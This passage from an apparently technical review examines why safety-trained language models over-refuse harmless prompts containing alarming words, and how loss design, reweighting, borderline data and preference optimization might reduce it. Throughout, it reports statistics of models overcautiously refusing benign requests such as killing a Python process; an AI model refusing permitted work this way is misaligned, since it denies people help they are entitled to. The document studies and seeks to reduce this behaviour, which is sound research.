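No model improved on both tests. With a different source of harmful requests, OR-Bench refusals again fell only for Qwen. Even that result depends on the target score, which Wu and colleagues say they fixed at 5 before trying other values. With a target of 2.5, Qwen refused 29.3% of the OR-Bench prompts, and with 7.5 it refused 49.4%. Results on plainly worded harmful requests were also mixed. Qwen's refusals rose from 92% to 98% on one test and fell from 66.4% to 63.4% on another.

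This may be partly because the harmless requests come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that includes questions such as how to reduce air pollution. The model can therefore learn from the groups that a request with a thriller setting can be harmless, but it gets little evidence that a request containing "kill" can be harmless too.

The same design could target triggers. A group for a harmless request could contain "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?", and a group for a harmful one could contain versions of the same violent request with and without the word "kill". The consistency loss would then penalize a model if its likelihood of refusing changed with the word while the request stayed the same.

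## Where would the debiasing loss go in a model that writes its answers?

The classifier methods are designed for data with one label per input, like the toy dataset. But a language model trains on every token of a written answer, so a developer has to decide which part of the answer the shortcut-only model or the example weight should affect.

### How the loss splits over an answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T is

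−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T−1)

Each term in the loss is the cross-entropy for one token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Few of these terms have much to do with the choice to refuse. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", a model can predict most of the rest of a stock refusal without using the prompt. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that models with and without safety training differ most in their predictions for the first few tokens. The choice can come later than the first token, though. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually comes within the first 20.

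Answers also differ in length. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a helpful answer has 300. If the developer averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, the helpful answer has 15 times the total weight of the refusal, although the opening tokens of both count equally. If the developer averages within each answer and then across answers, the two answers have equal weight, but each token of the refusal counts 15 times as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same choice for reinforcement learning. *LongWriter* (2024) averages over tokens because averaging within answers made its models worse at long outputs. *TAB-PO* (2026) normalizes by length to keep long outputs from dominating training.

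This choice can change how often a model refuses. In the toy dataset, averaging within answers raises the ratio of refusals to helpful answers at the opening token from 18:1 to 270:1 for prompts with a trigger. A model that used only the trigger would then refuse 99.6% of those prompts and 61% of the prompts without a trigger, up from 9.5%. The effect would be much smaller for a model that could tell all the prompts apart.

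### A product of experts on every token

The most literal translation of the classifier method multiplies the two models' probabilities at every token. The loss is the sum over all tokens of

−log softmax(log *p*ₜ + log *b*ₜ)[*y*ₜ]

Here *p*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the main and shortcut-only models' distributions over the next token, and the brackets select the probability of the correct token. In a small precedent from question answering, *Look to the Right* (2022) uses a product of experts for both the start and the end of the answer in a passage and adds the two losses.

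For written answers, the shortcut-only model has to be a language model with the same vocabulary as the main model, so it will learn a lot of ordinary language in addition to the shortcut. Suppose that after "I'm", the next word in the training answers is "sorry" 90% of the time and "happy" 10% of the time, and that both models already predict this. Their normalized product gives "sorry" a probability of 98.8%, which is too high, so training lowers the main model's own probability for "sorry" to 50%. The developer then discards the shortcut-only model and keeps a main model that has unlearned a correct prediction. The same would happen with any phrase that a weak language model can predict.

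One remedy is to restore the division by the label's overall frequency, which Clark and colleagues left out. For a token, the corresponding frequency is its probability given the earlier answer tokens but not the shortcut. The combined prediction is then proportional to

*p*ₜ × *b*(*y*ₜ | shortcut, earlier tokens) / *b*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens)

If the trigger doesn't change a token's probability, the ratio is 1 and the main model learns that token as usual. But the developer now needs two predictions from the weak model for every token, and the ratio can be very inaccurate for rare tokens.

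### A product of experts on the decision

A developer can avoid most of these problems by applying the product only to the choice between refusing and complying. To do this, the developer needs to read that choice from the main model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight typical refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight typical answer tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here". The log-odds of refusal, *z*, is the logarithm of the ratio of the total refusal-token probability to the total answer-token probability. *Steering to Say No* (2026) instead compares refusal tokens with all other tokens, while Wu and colleagues compare only the highest-scoring token from each list. Such lists are crude because a token like "I", which is on the refusal list, can also begin "I'd be happy to help".

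In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a special token in front of every training answer, one kind for refusals and another for responses. The model learns to produce this token first, which makes the choice between refusing and responding explicit. The refusal token's probability shows how strongly the model leans toward refusal. They used the token to adjust refusal rates without retraining, and did not combine it with a shortcut-only model.

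If *s* is the shortcut-only model's log-odds of refusal and σ converts log-odds into a probability, the decision loss is

- −log σ(*z* + *s*) when the model should refuse
- −log σ(−(*z* + *s*)) when it should comply

The developer adds the ordinary loss for the rest of the answer but must leave it out for the decision, or the main model will learn the trigger from it. With a special token, the developer replaces the loss on only that token. With word lists, the developer can still train the model to choose the right opening within each list.

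Suppose the main model gives refusal openings a total probability of 30% and answer openings 60%, whatever the prompt. Counting only the openings in these two lists, the probability of refusal is one third, and *z* is −0.69. The table uses the toy dataset's values for *s*, which are 2.89 with a trigger and −2.25 without one. As before, positive pushes are toward refusal.

| Prompt | Correct choice | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Refusal probability in the product | Product loss | Product push |
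|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blow up a balloon" | Comply | 0.41 | −0.33 | 90% | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| "Blow up a bridge" | Refuse | 1.10 | +0.67 | 90% | 0.11 | +0.10 |
| Harmless, no trigger | Comply | 0.41 | −0.33 | 5% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Harmful, no trigger | Refuse | 1.10 | +0.67 | 5% | 3.00 | +0.95 |

Over the 475 prompts with a trigger, the net push toward refusal is 292 in ordinary training and 22.5 in the product. The push in the product reaches zero when *z* does. The decision loss is one term alongside up to 300 others, so the developer may have to multiply it by a constant, which would be another setting to tune.

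### One weight for the whole answer

Reweighting is the easiest method to carry over. The developer multiplies the loss of the whole answer by one minus the shortcut-only model's probability for the correct choice:

(1 − *b*) × (sum of the token losses)

This requires just a shortcut-only classifier for prompts and a label for each answer. But the weight also affects what the model learns about writing. In the toy dataset, the 500 helpful answers keep only 14% of their original weight, and the 25 answers to harmless prompts with a trigger account for a third of the remaining weight. If those 25 answers all begin with a safety warning, the model may learn to add warnings to all its answers.

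Answer length also matters here, because the weights balance refusals and helpful answers only if every token counts equally. If the developer averages the loss within each answer, refusals again count 15 times as much as helpful answers at the opening token. The trigger would still be uninformative, but a model with no other evidence would refuse every prompt with 94% probability. A developer could avoid both problems by reweighting only the first few tokens of each answer and leaving the rest at full weight, if all tokens otherwise count equally.

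### What happens without the refusal sentence

An experiment with refusal wording gives some evidence about where in the answer the shortcut is learned. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models without prior chat training on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful prompts with safe answers. Most such answers begin with a stock refusal sentence and then give reasons. Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence, removed it, or removed the reasons, without changing the prompts. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with prompts from two harmful and two harmless test sets.

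| Safety answers in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal sentence among the reasons | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
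| Generic reasons only | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the refusal sentence raised compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%, and reasons that named the request raised it to 80%. A model trained only on reasons still refuses harmful requests, for example by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal. Safety fell slightly, as Mistral 7B's compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6% without the refusal sentence and to 8% with reasons that named the request.

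This is probably because a stock opening turns the first few tokens into a single label for all harmful prompts, and a trigger predicts that label well. Reasons begin differently for each request, so the model has to use more of the prompt to predict them. The refusal words themselves seem to matter less than the repetition. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only safety answer with "Thank you for asking!", XSTest compliance fell from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% when they replaced the stock refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones.

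Length does not explain the difference either. Reasons cut to one sentence averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the refusal sentence alone, but still led to far fewer false refusals in all four models tested.

In the most direct test, the refusal sentence appeared only in answers to training prompts that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with 50 harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance fell less for "steal", "drug" and "kill", by 12, 10 and 6 percentage points. The result for "money" is hard to interpret, because compliance with the "money" prompts also fell when a different word was chosen.

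These results support placing the debiasing loss at the start of the answer, but they don't show that the whole shortcut is learned there. With the refusal sentence at the end, XSTest compliance was still 11 points lower than with no refusal sentence. Some of that gap may come from the grading, which counted partial refusals as refusals.

Special refusal tokens are also a concern because they give every refusal the same opening by design. Jain and colleagues found that their tokens improved the overall accuracy of refusals, but most of the refusal categories they used, such as questions with missing information, were unrelated to safety. A special token might strengthen the shortcut from alarming words to refusal unless the developer also applies a product of experts to that token.

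### The reward model as a fourth place

Many developers also train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that a language model then learns to maximize through reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. The probability that it assigns to the preferred answer is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. Each pair has one label, so this is a classifier, and a product of experts simply adds the shortcut-only model's score difference:

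σ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to stop reward models from favouring long answers. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and their shortcut-only model had 560 million. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the text's meaning but not its length. They trained both models together, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had done for classifiers, and used only the main model during reinforcement learning. The printed formula takes logarithms of the scores themselves, which can be negative, so it is unclear exactly how they combined the models.

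Reinforcement learning made one language model's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model, compared with 14% longer with the debiased one. Human judges preferred the version trained with the debiased reward model in 57% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Debiasing reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.18 to 0.14 for that model's reward model, and from 0.39 to 0.24 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the length bias but may not remove it.

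Later work still focuses on style. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict the reward from length alone and then removes that relation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets features such as length, exclamation marks and bold text. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) leaves the product of experts out of its tests on flattery because that method was designed mainly for length. No published work seems to use a product of experts against a reward model's bias toward refusal.

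Such a product would need a different shortcut-only model, because one that takes only the prompt as input gives both answers the same score, and its contribution cancels out. The input must also indicate which answer is a refusal. If people preferred the refusal in 450 of 475 pairs with a trigger, the shortcut-only model would add 2.89 to the refusal's score, and the calculation would be the same as for the decision-level loss.

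Correcting for length can create a bias toward refusal, because refusals tend to be short. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each of 74,508 preference pairs to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. The model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on a test where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on safe prompts where the helpful answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the refusal.

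Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. More than a quarter had negative weights, which the researchers implemented by swapping the labels, so they taught the reward model to prefer the refusal. Resetting the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 cut the accuracy loss from 44 points to 13 and kept the improvement on the first test. A product of experts with a length-only model could have a similar side effect, since it also reduces what the main model learns from pairs where the longer answer is better.

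Some refusal bias comes from the reward's design. One hand-written reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives +3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, but only −1.5 for refusing a harmless request and +1.5 for answering it. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever the chance that a request is risky exceeds one third. The researchers chose this imbalance deliberately, and a developer who does not want it can change the numbers.

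Even with a perfect reward model, the prompts used in reinforcement learning could still be unbalanced, so a language model could earn a high average reward by refusing every prompt that contains a trigger.

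## Is mixing borderline prompts into safety data a form of reweighting?

Developers usually correct an unbalanced set of prompts by adding data rather than changing the loss. They collect borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, and train the model to answer them. This shifts the balance between refusing and complying, as example weights do. But new prompts can also cover harmless requests that were missing from the data, which reweighting cannot do.

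### Where the two are the same

Training minimizes a sum of losses over examples. If a prompt has loss ℓ, *k* copies of it add *k*ℓ to the sum, and so does one copy with a weight of *k*, so the gradients are equal too. In the toy dataset, including 18 copies of each of the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger is therefore the same as giving each prompt a weight of 18. Training in batches creates a small difference, because the copies end up in different batches and cause several small updates, while a heavily weighted prompt causes one large update.

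Even with equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers, averaging the loss within each answer gives more weight to each token in the shorter refusals. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching to this kind of averaging partway through fine-tuning so that long outputs would not dominate. With the answer lengths assumed earlier, 450 refusals would then outweigh 450 helpful answers by 15:1 at the opening token.

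### What new prompts change

The table shows what several changes to the toy dataset do to a model that uses only the trigger.

| Change to the data | Harmful to harmless, with trigger | Predicted harm | Harmful to harmless, no trigger | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 : 25 | 94.7% | 50 : 475 | 9.5% |
| Repeat the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger 18 times | 450 : 450 | 50% | 50 : 475 | 9.5% |
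| Add 425 new harmless prompts with a trigger | 450 : 450 | 50% | 50 : 475 | 9.5% |
| Add 425 ordinary harmless prompts without a trigger | 450 : 25 | 94.7% | 50 : 900 | 5.3% |
| Add 425 harmless prompts with a trigger and 425 harmful ones without | 450 : 450 | 50% | 475 : 475 | 50% |

Adding 425 borderline prompts makes the trigger's presence uninformative. Prompts without a trigger are still mostly harmless, so the model can still lower its loss by treating the lack of a trigger as a sign of safety. Correcting this would require harmful prompts in mild language, which a set of borderline prompts does not contain. If the developer instead added ordinary harmless prompts without the trigger, even a million of them would leave the predicted probability of harm for prompts with the trigger at 94.7%.

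Repeating old prompts and adding new ones look identical in the table, but a capable model learns different things from them. Suppose again that 20 of the 25 harmless prompts mention a balloon. After 18 repeats, the model has seen 360 examples with balloons and can memorize the other five prompts, so it may still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. It can't memorize 425 new prompts on many subjects as easily, so it is more likely to learn what they have in common.

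New prompts also dilute label errors. If five of the 25 "harmless" prompts are really harmful, repeating the group 18 times produces 90 wrong examples out of 450. Adding 425 correctly labelled prompts instead gives the same total with only five wrong examples.

### What developers publish

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its models on both harmful prompts and borderline ones, which resemble harmful prompts but should be answered. One example asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta used a higher ratio of borderline prompts in the more difficult risk areas. It also adjusted the mix for model size, because the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to become about as safe. For languages other than English, Meta kept adding harmful and borderline prompts while monitoring both violations and false refusals.

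This procedure resembles group DRO done by hand. The developers measure the error on two groups and add data for a group when its result is unsatisfactory, whereas group DRO would raise its weight. Adding data also widens coverage, but there is no formula for how much to add. Meta did not publish the ratios.

Later model reports give little more detail. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super partly on synthetic prompts designed to provoke false refusals, and added a reinforcement learning environment aimed at reducing such refusals. *Nemotron 3 Super* gives no amounts for either, though the fine-tuning data had over 7 million samples.

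*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the safety data for the open model Apertus-8B include 120,349 harmless examples with direct answers (5.5% of the training mix) and 10,713 with "bounded" answers (0.5%). These shares are almost proportional to the number of examples, so the two kinds had about the same weight per example.

### Experiments with the ratio

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. With 500 to 1,000 of them, LLaMA 7B became much safer and lost no measurable general ability. With 2,000, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few prompts like those in XSTest, but they didn't test this, since they varied only the number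 of harmful prompts.

Going from 100 to 2,000 harmful prompts multiplies the odds of harm by 20 if the new prompts are like the old ones. That adds about 3.0 to the log-odds of harm for every prompt, with or without a trigger. The model refuses more of everything, but the added prompts don't help it distinguish "kill weeds" from a violent request.

Changing the share of ordinary prompts has a similar effect. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on harmful Arabic prompts paired with refusals, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Without any helpful examples in training, three models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Mixing in ordinary helpful examples prevented this, but the best ratio differed between models.

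For the model ALLaM, raising the helpful share from 70% to 95% cut false refusals from 28.1% to 17.7% but lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Another model, Fanar, refused 79.0% of harmful prompts at a helpful share of 95%, and reached 90.0% only when the share was lowered to 80%. Zbib and colleagues did not keep the amount of training the same across ratios, so some of these differences may have other causes.

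Of the five models, only Fanar clearly improved on both harmful and harmless prompts with the selected mix. The other four refused more harmful prompts, but their false refusals stayed about the same or rose substantially. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from refusing 69.9% of harmful prompts to 92.4%, and from refusing 8.3% of harmless ones to 18.6%.

False refusals can also spread beyond the subject of the safety data. In *Safety for Whom?*, training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on such prompts from 9% to 85%, but also raised its false refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with politics, so political trigger words can explain little of this increase. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse in general. Adding borderline prompts only about politics might not have prevented this.

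### When the answers matter more than the balance

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 15,000 borderline prompts. One language model wrote prompts that sounded dangerous, another judged whether they were, and the researchers kept only harmless prompts that at least one model in a pool had refused. This filter amounts to giving zero weight to every prompt that no model in the pool refused.

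They then took models with no prior chat training and fine-tuned them on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 FalseReject prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on SORRY-Bench (a set of harmful prompts) and the hard part of OR-Bench.

| General examples | FalseReject prompts | Safe answers, SORRY-Bench | Useful answers, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | None | 94.67% | 44.58% |
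| Ordinary instructions | 1,300 | 95.56% | 64.67% |
| Reasoning examples | None | 32.89% | 98.33% |
| Reasoning examples | 1,300 | 97.78% | 100.0% |

The first two rows are what one would expect from reweighting, apart from the slight gain in safety, but the last two are not. The added prompts are all harmless and all are answered, so training on them should make a model more compliant, yet safe answers to harmful prompts tripled.

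The form of the answers probably explains this. Each one gives information about a safe reading of the prompt and warns about an unsafe one. A model can copy this pattern on harmful prompts too.

The pattern also makes the scores hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as safe if the prompt is harmful and as useful if the prompt is harmless. A model that gave such an answer to everything would score 100% on both tests, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. So the results show that the dataset reduces flat refusals, but they are weak evidence that models learned to recognize intent.

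### 248 matched prompts against 22,000 general ones

Xue and colleagues compared harmless prompts matched to the safety data with a much larger general set. To make the matched prompts, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrite the prompt with as few changes as possible so that only those events remained. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new prompt, they repeated the extraction.

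They call the rewritten prompts refusal triggers. Elsewhere, "trigger" also covers alarming words such as "steal", which the rewriting removes while keeping the phrases around them. A model trained on these prompts learns that mentions of filing cabinets are harmless, but it doesn't learn that the word "kill" can be harmless too.

Each dataset combined the harmful prompts with either 248 matched prompts or about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The main model was a version of Llama 3 8B modified to remove its refusals. The table includes grade-school maths problems and harmless prompts from JailbreakBench.

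| Training | Harmless data | Refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Refused, JailbreakBench harmless | Refused, maths | Complied, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.83% | 10% | 0% | 85.71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | General | 99.85% | 96% | 95.75% | 1.36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Matched | 59.21% | 56% | 0.99% | 7.95% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 98.48% | 67% | 0% | 8.22% |
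| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 57.09% | 18% | 0% | 25.33% |

The matched prompts prevented many more false refusals than a general set about 90 times as large. The model also became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. After fine-tuning with the general data, it refused harmless OR-Bench prompts slightly more often than harmful SORRY-Bench ones. With the matched data, it refused 59% of the harmless prompts and 92% of the harmful ones.

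In Xue and colleagues' table, supervised fine-tuning with matched data raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 16.83% to 59.21%, and none of their five harmless tests improved on the starting level. This contradicts their claim that the method brings refusals below that level. The method limits the added refusals from safety training but does not eliminate them.

The fine-tuning result for the general data also looks too bad to be typical. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse nearly all grade-school maths problems, and the models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* kept their general abilities with a similar amount of Alpaca data. Perhaps each update drew equally from both datasets, so the model saw the few harmful prompts repeatedly. The reinforcement learning runs are a better comparison, since neither version refused any maths problems. In those runs, the matched data still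 lowered OR-Bench refusals by 41 points, but compliance with harmful prompts was three times as high.

### Weight without coverage

Another experiment in the same paper weighted the loss on harmful prompts by α and the loss on harmless ones by 1 − α, and varied α. Xue and colleagues then measured how often the fine-tuned model refused the rewritten prompts, which the original model had refused 3.63% of the time.

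With α = 1, the harmless data had no weight and the model refused 100% of the rewritten prompts. With α = 0.2, each harmless example counted four times as much as a harmful one, but the model still refused 71.37%. Because the first run in effect had no harmless data, the drop in refusals reflects both adding that data and weighting it more heavily, so the weighting alone may account for only part of the drop.

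In the toy dataset, the same weights would reduce the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts with a trigger from 18:1 to 4.5:1, which corresponds to an 82% probability of harm. If no harmless prompts contained a trigger, reweighting could not lower the probability of harm for prompts with one.

A more direct test of coverage kept the method the same and changed how closely the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones. GPT-4o rewrote the matched prompts again, dropping one detail in some versions and several in others. The model refused 21.11% of ordinary requests from a collection called Koala after fine-tuning with the original matched prompts. It refused 54.56% when the prompts had lost one detail and 60.34% when they had lost several, about the same as with general Alpaca data (57.22%).

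Looser matches also made the model safer, lowering its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 7.95% to about 4%. Close matches seem to weaken refusals of harmful prompts somewhat, because the two kinds of prompt share so much wording.

### Do refusals in the training data cause false refusals?

A paper from 2025 appears to contradict this whole account. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, trained models to be safe without showing them a single refusal. They combined 20,000 Alpaca instructions with 1,000 harmful prompts and harmful answers, and penalized the model for producing those answers. One version of the penalty is

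−log(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability of the harmful answer. Another pushes each predicted token away in meaning from the corresponding token in the harmful answer.

As the models became safe, they refused more and more harmless XSTest prompts. Models trained in the ordinary way, with safe answers to the same prompts, showed the same tradeoff between safety and false refusals. The researchers conclude that refusals in the training data are not the cause of over-refusal.

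The experiment did show that a model can learn to over-refuse without examples of refusals. But this finding fits the trigger-based account better than it first seems. If a model can only refuse or comply, 1 − *q* is the probability of refusing, so the penalty is exactly the cross-entropy loss for a refusal. In the toy dataset, the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger would push the model toward refusal just as strongly as before. The experiment's data also had the usual imbalance, with harmful prompts drawn from sets of attacks and harmless ones from ordinary instructions, so alarming words were still associated with the discouraged behaviour after the refusals were removed.

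Kim and Kim's results do conflict with a single trade-off curve between safety and compliance with harmless prompts. They found that the wording of the safe answers matters a great deal, and that the gap between stock refusal sentences and reasons grew with the amount of safety data. With refusal sentences alone, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 48% to 16% as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048. With reasons alone, it was still 71% at 1,024 examples, where both versions complied with at most 3% of the harmful prompts in either test. Two models can therefore be about equally safe while one answers three times as many harmless prompts as the other. Tests on which nearly every model scores close to zero could hide some difference in safety, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

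Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also tried adding borderline prompts. They extracted the toxic words from their 1,000 harmful prompts and generated five harmless prompts for each word, 3,335 in total. Another language model wrote helpful answers to them. With this data added, Llama 7B did not become as safe as it had without it. When they strengthened the penalty to compensate, the model began to answer in languages other than English. They suspect that training on generated text damaged the model.

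Another possible explanation is the balance of the data. With 3,335 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, a prompt containing a toxic word has only a 23% chance of being harmful, so the model could learn to treat these words as a sign to answer. The new prompts also gave the model thousands of examples of complying, while the penalty gave it no examples of what to write instead of a harmful answer. A fairer test would add about 1,000 borderline prompts, divided among the toxic words in proportion to how often each appears in the harmful prompts.

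## Can preference training protect both benign and harmful prompts?

Unlike that last experiment, preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers in which annotators have marked one as better. The better answer is a refusal when the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer when it is harmless. A developer could treat the two kinds of prompt as groups and, as in group DRO, concentrate training on whichever has the higher loss. A method like this exists for preference training, but its developers tested it on opinions, not refusals.

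### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. For a prompt *x* with the preferred answer *y*₁ and the rejected answer *y*₂, the loss is

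−log σ(β [log(*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *p*ref(*y*₁ | *x*)) − log(*p*(*y*₂ | *x*) / *p*ref(*y*₂ | *x*))])

The margin is everything inside σ. It is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the reference model. The setting β, often 0.1, scales the margin.

Suppose a model can give only one refusal and one helpful answer. For "blow up a bridge", the margin is β times the increase in the log-odds of refusal from the reference model, and for "blow up a balloon" it is β times the decrease. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 on every pair, including pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong.

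DPO can strengthen a shortcut considerably. Among the 475 toy prompts with a trigger, annotators prefer the refusal in 450 cases. A model that uses only the trigger has its lowest loss at a margin of 2.89. With β = 0.1, this requires the log-odds of refusal to rise by 28.9. A model that started at even odds would then refuse practically every prompt with a trigger, compared with 94.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Real training usually stops long before that, but it still makes refusal more likely on prompts with a trigger.

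A positive margin also doesn't mean the model complies. If training lowers the log-odds of refusing the balloon question from 2.89 to 1.39, the margin is positive, but the model still refuses 80% of the time.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average DPO loss with the largest group loss, as group DRO does for classifiers. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, but that usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of answers the model samples for one prompt.

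The method updates the group weights as group DRO does, but each step uses a single pair drawn at random from all *N* pairs. Small groups are rarely drawn, so the method multiplies the loss in the weight update and the gradient in the model update by *N* / *N*g, where *N*g is the number of pairs in the group. For example, pairs from the 25 harmless toy prompts with a trigger come up in 2.5% of steps, and their loss and gradient are multiplied by 40. The original algorithm's convergence guarantee still holds if the developer trains only the last layer, because the loss is then convex.

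The main experiment used survey questions that people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered. Each country was a group with 309 to 712 questions. The preferred answer was the country's most common one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, with a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the country where the model did worst, and a smaller gap between countries. Most of the weight went to two countries on which the model had already performed poorly before preference training. In simulations with two groups, the method also beat weights based only on group size, which cannot correct for one group being harder to learn.

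"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" lists helpful and harmful data as possible groups but does not test them. Its method adds the group to the prompt so that the model can give the right country's opinion. This would not carry over to harmful prompts, because a developer cannot tell a deployed model whether a prompt is harmful. The model has to determine that itself.

The choice of groups matters even more. Suppose the toy dataset has only two groups, harmful and harmless, and the model again uses only the trigger. It can reduce the loss to about 0.26 in both groups while preferring refusal with 95% probability for every prompt with a trigger. The 25 harmless prompts with a trigger are only 5% of the harmless group, so the group's average loss stays low even though their loss is high. Protecting benign prompts as a single group therefore doesn't prevent the model from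 using the shortcut.

With the usual four groups, the shortcut no longer helps, because a trigger-only model does best by keeping every margin at zero, which means behaving exactly like the reference model. But if the reference model already refuses 94.7% of prompts with a trigger, the new model will too.

### Robustness without named groups

A developer without group labels can instead guard against shifts from the training distribution. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* by minimizing the highest expected DPO loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. They use two measures of distance.

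Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. With this measure, the worst nearby distribution is a reweighting of the existing pairs, and each pair's weight is proportional to

exp((loss − average loss) / τ)

A smaller τ puts more weight on the pairs with the highest losses. For a trigger-only model of the toy dataset, τ = 1 would initially give each harmless prompt with a trigger 18 times the weight of a harmful one, which balances the 25 harmless prompts against the 450 harmful ones. The weights change with the losses, so the model would settle at an 81% probability of harm for a trigger, or 57% with τ = 0.1. The method gives the exceptions more weight without anyone naming the trigger, but it has the usual weaknesses of reweighting when pairs are mislabelled or missing.

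Wasserstein distance measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, so nearby distributions can contain slightly altered examples. Xu and colleagues approximate the Wasserstein version by adding to the DPO loss a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear and tested it on preferences that shifted toward anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. They also trained small Llama models on one set of quality scores, such as truthfulness, and tested them on others. On general benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B trained with the Kullback-Leibler version and τ = 0.01 scored 75% on instruction following, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO, but its multistep reasoning score fell from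 44% to 36%.

The first of those benchmark gains may be due more to the baseline than to robustness. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trained the same 8B model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model, and it reached 75.4% on the instruction test.

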